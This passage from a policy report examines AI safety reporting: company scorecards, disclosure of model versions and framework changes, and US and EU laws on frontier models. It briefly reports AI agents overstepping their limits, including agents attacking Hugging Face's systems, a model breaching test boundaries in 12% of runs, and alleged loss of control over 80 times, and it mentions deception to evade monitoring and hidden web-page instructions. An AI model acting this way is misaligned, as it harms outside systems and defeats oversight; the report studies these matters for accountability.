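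A safety report published on launch day can still come after the developer has begun using the model internally. The Astra card's section on internal deployment describes encrypted checkpoints, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. This is more than most developers disclose, but the section doesn't say when internal use began, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long the company used the model before the public knew what it could do.

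Companies could publish a short notice when they start using a significantly more capable model internally, giving the date, the main risks and the controls in place. They could fairly object that early results are often wrong, that the model will change before release, and that rivals would learn what is coming. A confidential notice to a government or a trusted evaluator would address the concern about rivals, much as Kolt and colleagues proposed for sensitive training details. A company can also disclose a preliminary finding on an unreleased model without revealing how the model works, as OpenAI did in its statement of August 7. Each company decides whether to give such notice unless it has a legal duty covering internal use, of the kind California's SB 53 has begun to introduce.

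### Did the tests work, or did it take an incident?

Mythos Preview is the best evidence that testing alone can slow a launch. Anthropic withheld it because of what the model could do, three months before the Hugging Face break-in. Astra's Critical rating also came from evaluations, and OpenAI's internal tests found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it.

OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it introduced strict controls on its own training and evaluation after the Hugging Face incident, to fix weaknesses the incident had revealed. It also built the test with off-limits systems after the incident, using the kind of task that had led to the break-in. UK AISI likewise based its simulation on real cases in which models had attacked open-source projects. The decision on GPT-6.1 became public within days of a further pause in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same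 test results would have stopped a launch in the spring.

These cases suggest that developers have become fairly good at measuring dangerous abilities before release. They were much less prepared for models that would use those abilities without permission, and they learned to test for this mostly from incidents. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules, and Barez called for independent oversight, because companies that stop voluntarily can also decide to continue.

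Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match its test with off-limits systems, and Astra never attacked those systems in that test. In UK AISI's simulation, which presents a similar temptation in a different setting, the same model went out of bounds in 12% of runs.

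## Counts across companies: what the scorecards measure and find

Most of the late, thin or missing reports described so far drew attention because a journalist, a lawmaker or a rival's researcher complained about them, so these cases can't show how common the problem is. Measuring that requires asking the same questions about many companies, including those nobody complained about. Several research groups have done this since 2025, but each group asked different questions, and none of their overall scores measures safety reports alone.

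### Companies report abilities more often than safety tests

Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53% for the White House commitments, with company scores ranging from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Two of the researchers separately judged each of the 16 companies on 30 items, using only what the company had published by December 31, 2024.

All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which makes commercial sense because a list of a model's abilities also works as advertising. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had reported safety evaluations, and five (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) had reported the results of adversarial testing. The commitment asks for both, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had reported both.

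The individual items are more informative than the overall scores. Anthropic, for example, got full marks for watermarking because it makes no audio or image models, and some signatories hardly develop models. But the items are crude, since a company gets the same point for a brief statement about its tests as for a hundred pages of results. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The study's main weakness now is its age, because its evidence predates the releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

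A broader index suggests that companies became less open in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to how customers use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, and Mistral lost 37, more than two-thirds. OpenAI lost 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between 2 and 6.

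The scores behind these falls are not directly comparable, because the researchers substantially rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. In 2024 they also required companies to submit their own transparency reports, but in 2025 they gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so part of Mistral's fall may reflect less cooperation with the index. That can't explain Meta's fall, because Meta submitted a report.

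There is also some direct evidence of companies becoming less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model.

Only five of this index's 100 indicators are about risks, and another five are about safeguards built into the model, so a company can score high without testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities. For example, it could be very open about its training data without saying whether its model could help someone make a weapon. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, though it was missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with a safety framework.

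Companies tend to publish risk evaluations but often leave out the details that outsiders would need to repeat them. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions in a weapons test may look more dangerous than it is, and one trained on the prompts in a refusal test may look safer than it is.

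### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies for its Summer 2026 index. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI and its governance used this evidence to grade the companies in the areas they knew best. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment only |
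|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The scores use the American scale, on which an A is 4.0. (The institute's tables give OpenAI a C, but its text gives the same score a C+.)

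The last column is the most relevant to safety reports because it covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation and outside testing. The top three companies have the same grade in that column. xAI scores higher than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment but lower overall, because the overall grade also covers areas such as whistleblowing, privacy and military work.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute on policy or for not cooperating with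 it.

The direct effect on the grades is probably small. Those two indicators are among ten in one of the six areas, so if the reviewers weighted every indicator equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade. The area on "existential safety", meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, counts for a sixth, and no company got more than a D+ in it. Leaving it out would raise the grades at the top, but going by the published letter grades, the first four companies would stay in the same order. The institute's views therefore affect the harshness of the grades more than the ranking.

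A bigger weakness is that outsiders can't reproduce the grades. The institute publishes its evidence, but it let each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator and keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed on a C+ or gave widely different grades that averaged out to one.

The index also looks at only one flagship model per company. The institute writes that no company ran a human uplift trial on the model selected for the index. But Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released four months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the finding should not be read as saying that no company runs them.

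### Whether customers get the model that was tested

A safety report is much less useful if it describes a different model from the one people are using. After launch, a company can train a model further, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust the filters around it without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if it materially affects users and the company doesn't disclose it.

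The study examined nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 Labs. One researcher answered 29 questions about each company from public documents and ordinary API access. The questions covered version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, and whether outsiders can link a safety evaluation to a particular version. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

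The individual answers are more revealing than the totals:

| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names in the API | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents a way for customers to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1, in part |
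| Lets outsiders verify that the model being served is the one it evaluated | 0 |

Of the nine companies, only Mistral and DeepSeek had no quantitative safety metrics. The other seven publish test results, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the results apply to the model a customer is paying for.

For example, an auditor might want to check a refusal rate in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. The card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", names for products that can change over time. The API offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card which one it tested. If the auditor gets a different refusal rate, there are at least three possible explanations: OpenAI has changed the model, the auditor has tested the wrong version, or the original figure was wrong.

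Anthropic came closest to solving this. It wrote in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released version, and the model's API name refers to one fixed version. But some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a good way to estimate the worst the model could do, but it means some scores don't come from the model customers receive. Customers also have to trust Anthropic about which version they are getting, and they can't see whether the filters and standing instructions match those in the tests.

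Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. It listed these changes in its public release notes, but a business that had built its software on that name would still have had its model replaced repeatedly.

Hashes can solve part of the problem. A hash is a short code computed from a model's files that changes if the files do. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with one, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and check later that it is still the same. OpenAI or Anthropic could publish hashes too, but outsiders don't have the files for closed models, so an auditor with access would still need to confirm them.

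Outsiders could instead rerun a company's tests and look for differences, but the terms of service may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting such work. They read the terms fairly broadly, since only Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five have clauses about competing products that could plausibly be used to prohibit it.

The study's main weakness is that one person did the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so the study can't show how often two scorers would disagree. This makes the totals less reliable. Meta's low total also partly reflects the limited access to its API during the study.

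The zero in the last row of the table is more reliable, because the researchers looked for counterexamples and anyone could refute it by finding one company that offers such a check. But it doesn't show that any company serves a different model from the one it tested. Meta says it released the version of Muse Spark that it tested, and that may well be true, but its customers can't confirm it.

The link can also break when a company turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it act on its own. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that only four had their own system card. For the other 26, a card for the underlying model may cover some of the same risks, but it may not cover the risks that the tools add, such as the hidden instructions on web pages that OpenAI had to test for in Deep Research.

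### Changes to the frameworks behind the reports

A safety report often concludes that a model is below a threshold in the company's framework. Readers need to know whether the company has moved that threshold to compare the conclusion with one from a year earlier. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies disclose such changes. It collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions, then traced 710 commitments from one version to the next.

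He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. On this strict test, companies failed to disclose 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if companies get credit for mentioning the general type of commitment that changed, for example by writing that they had made their safeguard requirements less prescriptive. Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

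OpenAI's original framework included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version replaced this with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's change log mentioned the change. Google DeepMind's definition of a threshold for AI research once included, as an example, doubling the rate of progress seen in 2020–2024. The company later removed both the doubling figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

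About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, the share is just under half of all changes. On the strict test, companies failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, and no other person coded them independently. Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50. They largely agreed with him about whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less about whether the company had fully or only partly announced the change. The gap between 64% and 30% depends on that distinction, so the two figures are best treated as a range. A check by human coders would also be useful because Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

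Anthropic has shown that fuller disclosure is practical by publishing marked-up copies that show every edit in five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, in which it loosened its commitment to pause development.

### What a published test result should include

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a company should report about a test for dangerous abilities. It begins with tests in chemistry and biology. Among other things, it asks for:

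- the ability being tested and the threat it relates to;
- the number of questions and how the company graded the answers;
- the version of the model, its safeguards and the elicitation methods;
- the uncertainty in the score;
- a comparison with human performance;
- the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5 Pro on tacit laboratory knowledge is a good example for applying these items. The result includes a human expert baseline of 80%, which makes the model's score of 81.67% much easier to interpret. OpenAI also reported Pro separately from the standard GPT-5.5, which helps with the item on the model's version and setup.

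The item on uncertainty matters because Pro's lead over the experts is only 1.67 percentage points. If the test had 60 questions, Pro's score of 81.67% would mean 49 correct answers, and 48 would have matched the experts. The margin of error would be about 10 points. Even with 600 questions, it would be about 3 points, still larger than Pro's lead. So the result is good evidence that Pro performs at about the experts' level, but weak evidence that it is better.

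The last item is what the company would do with the result. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, so beating the experts on this test did not move Pro into a higher category. Readers would want to know whether any score would have made OpenAI consider the Critical level. If not, they can still learn something about the model from the test, but the result had little bearing on the decision to release Pro.

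Google's cybersecurity result for Gemini 3.1 Pro would do much worse on this list, because Google reported it without a score showing how close the model was to the critical level.

STREAM is limited because a company can describe a poor test in perfect detail, and because outsiders can't verify that the company ran the test as described. But a clear description makes a poor test much easier to spot.

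### Why page counts mislead

The length of a safety report is easy to measure but can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5 card has 40 pages, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200. Abraham and Bucknall used seven criteria to judge whether outsiders could trace each company's safety evaluations to particular model versions. OpenAI met four and Anthropic met five. The difference was that Anthropic had named the version it tested, which requires only one line of text.

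The longer card may well be better in other ways, since it can describe more tests in more detail. But extra pages may have little to do with safety, as in SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6. Important results can also be hard to find in a long document, as UK AISI's were in the card for GPT-6 Astra.

A short card can make a company seem to have published less than it has. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is nine pages long and relies on older documents. Counting only the card would leave those documents out, but including them would credit Google for pages that contain no results for the new model.

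Counting items has a similar problem. OpenAI, Meta and xAI each got credit for four of the seven questions, though Meta's score relied on its thin model card for Llama 4. Quickly checking a report for the version tested, the results on severe risks and the names of outside testers is more informative than either count.

### Nobody has measured reporting lag across all releases

None of these studies measures how many days companies take to publish safety reports, and there appears to be no public dataset that does so for all releases. Several studies include something related to timing:

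| Study | Closest item to reporting lag | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | Any item on timing |
| Wan and colleagues | Whether the company disclosed its risk evaluations "concurrent with release" | The number of days, and any model except the flagship |
| Future of Life Institute | None | Publication dates are not among the 37 indicators |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Whether the company repeats and republishes its evaluations after an update | The time between the update and the new results |
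| Zhu | The dates of framework versions | Reports on individual models |

It is therefore impossible to say what share of releases have a report on the first day, or whether that share is rising. The cases in earlier sections show that long delays happen and that some companies now publish reports sooner, but these cases are not a random sample.

A dataset that could answer these questions would need:

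- every release by the chosen companies, including previews, cheaper versions and models that never got a report;
- the date of first public access and who could use the model then;
- the date of the report's first edition, with an archived copy;
- the version tested and the version released;
- a note of what the first edition contained, so that a placeholder doesn't count as a full report;
- a consistent rule for releases that rely on an older model's report.

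The first item matters because a list of published reports leaves out every model without one. Archived copies are needed because companies edit their documents. The "last updated" date on xAI's Grok 4 card doesn't show when the first edition came out. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a framework's text without giving it a new version label, and the same could easily happen to a model card.

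Average lag can also mislead, because it leaves out models that never get a report. Suppose two companies each release ten models. The first publishes nine reports on release day and the tenth 50 days after release, so its average lag is five days. The second publishes five reports on release day and never publishes the other five. Its average lag is zero, so it looks better even though half its models have no report. A fairer measure is the share of all releases with a report on release day, after a week and after a month. On release day, that share would be 90% for the first company and 50% for the second.

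Keenable's rough figures imply that ten developers released about 85 models in 2025. Two people could independently record the dates for each release and compare their answers. This should take far less effort than the 2025 transparency index, which took its team a year.

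## California's SB 53 and the other US state laws

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, was the first US state law to set a deadline for safety reports. Since January 1, 2026, it has required companies to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028.

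In the first public accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. The accusation was not about a late or missing report.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 is weaker than the bill it replaced, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, lawmakers dropped the older bill's most controversial provision, which would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm. They also removed third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

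The remaining provisions mostly require developers to publish documents, report to the state and follow their own safety frameworks. Lawmakers stopped relying on voluntary reporting because, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, the developer of a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be covered, since these add up to 1.1 × 10^26. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.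 Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

This definition means companies don't get to decide which of their models count as frontier models. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 no system card because it was "not a frontier model", but under SB 53 that depends on how much computing went into the model. Outsiders often can't check the figure, though, because many developers don't publish it.

### What the report must contain

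SB 53 calls the document a transparency report, and a system card or model card counts as one if it has the required contents.

| Who must publish it | Required contents |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | The developer's website and a way to contact it; the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under the safety framework |

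The developer has to publish the report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies to an older model that the developer has substantially modified. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

The required contents are narrow, because "catastrophic risk" covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. So a report can comply without mentioning bias, flattery or how the model handles conversations about self-harm. It could also omit a finding like SplxAI's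 that GPT-4.1 was easier to lead off topic than GPT-4o.

SB 53 also "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It sets no minimum testing time either, so a company could fit its tests into one week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and still comply if its framework allowed this.

Companies may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This improves on the voluntary promises, under which a company could leave out a result without disclosing that it existed.

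### Would the late cards of 2025 have broken the law?

SB 53's duty to publish applies only to deployments after January 1, 2026, so none of the late cards of 2025 broke the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) explained this limit before Newsom signed the bill. The same releases are still good test cases if we suppose that they happened in 2026 and that every developer was above the revenue threshold.

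| Release | When the safety report came out | Main question under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days after first public access | Was the "experimental" release mainly for evaluating the model? |
| Deep Research | 23 days after | Was the underlying model new or substantially modified? |
| GPT-4.1 | Never | Did the model pass the computing threshold? |
| Grok 4 | 8 to 42 days after | Did the model pass the computing threshold? |

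The computing threshold matters in all four cases. If Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it, Google's best defence would be that it released the model to get feedback. That argument would be hard to sustain because paying subscribers could use the model for their own work from the first day. The word "experimental" has no legal effect by itself. For Deep Research, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the model wasn't new, because it was an early version of the unreleased o3.

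A report published on time can still break the law if it is incomplete. A large developer has to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no results on dangerous capabilities. Google might reply that it can only summarise assessments it has carried out, but launching without them would raise a second problem, because its framework would have to describe how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

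Updates are harder to judge because SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to describe in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. If the maker of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, replaces it in April with a version that is better at coding, the company's own criteria will partly determine whether it has to publish a new report.

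SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, but its card is dated July 14. If the model passed the computing threshold, the company had to publish the required information on its website by July 8. The card's date doesn't show whether it did, because the information could have appeared in an earlier edition of the card or in another document.

Vetted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program had access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before Google published its model card. Under SB 53, that gap would matter only if Google gave them the model mainly for their own work rather than for evaluation.

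The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The law doesn't specify whether a report that is 40 days late counts as one violation or 40. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law without risking this fine. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

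### Information that goes only to the state

SB 53 covers internal deployment through confidential reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

Quarterly summaries are better than nothing, but they are slow compared with the pace of development. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least 36 days before the public could read about it. A developer on a quarterly schedule could start using such a model the day after filing a summary and not have to file another for almost three months.

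Developers also have 15 days to tell the same office about a "critical safety incident". If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is strict. It covers the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
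- a developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow this list is. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems for more than two days, but no one has reported any deaths or injuries. Unless the damage was enormous, only the last item, on deception, could apply, and it exempts tests designed to bring out that deception. The exemption may not help OpenAI, which was testing hacking ability, but the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself. Outsiders can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

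Since so much of this is confidential, the law relies heavily on employees to reveal violations. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

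These protections might not have covered the people who told reporters about OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o and o3. They don't cover disclosures to newspapers, some of the sources were outside testers, and a short testing period isn't a violation unless it breaks the company's framework. An OpenAI safety employee could take the same complaint to the Attorney General today, but to be protected would need reasonable cause to believe that the schedule broke the framework or created a catastrophic danger.

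### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) has the same date, so the report was on time. The release was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. Midas said OpenAI had put the model in that category but didn't appear to have added those safeguards before release.

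OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

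Midas answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but ambiguity is a weaker defence than it sounds. SB 53 excuses false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, but it has no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework. If the explanation in the system card materially changed the rule, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework and justify the change. Midas has the better argument on timing, because OpenAI could have clarified the wording before launching a model whose compliance depended on it.

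Midas made further claims in September 2026, this time about what OpenAI published in its safety reports. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, describes them. OpenAI committed in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, to giving each new model a risk level from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

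OpenAI said it complies with the law. It had rated these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still considers the basis of its approach, and it said the May document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical in that area. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to Midas, the older framework doesn't assess that risk separately.

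If the May document is OpenAI's SB 53 framework, OpenAI's system cards have to summarise the assessments made under it. OpenAI might then have assigned the levels and failed to publish them, or never assigned them. The second would be the more serious failure, but readers of the cards can't tell which happened, if either did.

### California's response

In February, the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There is no public record of a penalty or ruling on any of Midas's claims.

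California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each penalty is a tiny fraction of SB 53's maximum, but the total could be large if a court counts many violations.

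The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI promised secure and monitored testing but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

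OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published after the attack. OpenAI did publish a lot about that incident, but the dispute over the other incidents is harder to judge because outsiders don't know how serious most of them were.

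### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it close to California's law, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

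Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which uses much the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
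| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

New York's main addition is a new state office that can write detailed rules, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office could matter a lot for safety reports because it might be able to clarify terms such as a "substantially modified" model by regulation, and could revise the definitions as models change. California's lawmakers would have to amend SB 53 to define that term more precisely.

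Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) explain that these reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Large developers will also have to send the agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, as in California.

A developer that sells its model nationwide will have to comply with all three laws. One carefully written system card could probably satisfy most of their publishing requirements, but meeting their different rules on incident reporting and audits will take more work.

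### What an auditor could check

Illinois' audits are the biggest difference between the three laws. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes them as a move from relying only on developers' own documents towards independent verification. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law has rules on the auditor's access, keeping records and publishing the results.

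A reader of a system card sees only what the company chose to write. With enough access to files and staff, an auditor could check:

- whether the model that customers use is the version the company tested;
- when each test began and ended, and whether the card leaves out any bad results;
- whether managers had the test results before they approved the launch;
- whether the promised safeguards were running on the first day;
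- when staff began using the model, and under what controls.

An auditor could have settled much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex by reading the tests of the model's autonomy and the advice of OpenAI's internal panel, then checking which safeguards were in place at launch. It would still have had to interpret the framework. An auditor could also compare hashes to confirm that customers get the model the company tested.

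The audits have limits too. They verify that a developer complies with its own safety framework, as the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary notes, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. A yearly audit may also come too late to affect a launch. If a company releases a model in January and the auditor examines it in December, customers may already be using its successor.

The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too critical. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That protection could encourage developers to accept outside checks voluntarily, but it could also lead them to seek the most lenient certifier.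 AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. It is unclear whether either bill became law.

### Federal action

No federal law sets a deadline for safety reports. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The promise of an auditor goes further than the White House commitments of July 2023, which four of the six companies had signed. But the accord is voluntary, and the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. Illinois, by contrast, will be able to fine a company that skips the audit the state requires.

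The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a false claim in a system card could give it grounds to act. That power doesn't create a duty to publish a report.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws on AI. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

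A good argument for one national standard is that developers would have one set of forms and deadlines instead of three or more. Whether it would help readers of safety reports depends on what it requires, and a federal rule without a publication deadline could give them less than California's law already does.

The order didn't cancel any state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation. Midas was still making claims under SB 53 in September 2026. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. It also lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard in place of its own rules on reporting critical safety incidents. That option doesn't cover transparency reports, which developers must still publish by the day of deployment.

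## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models. Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act send the regulator a detailed report on each model by the time it reaches the EU market. That report is confidential, and the public may get only a summary, which has no deadline. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced a fine.

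### Which models the Act covers

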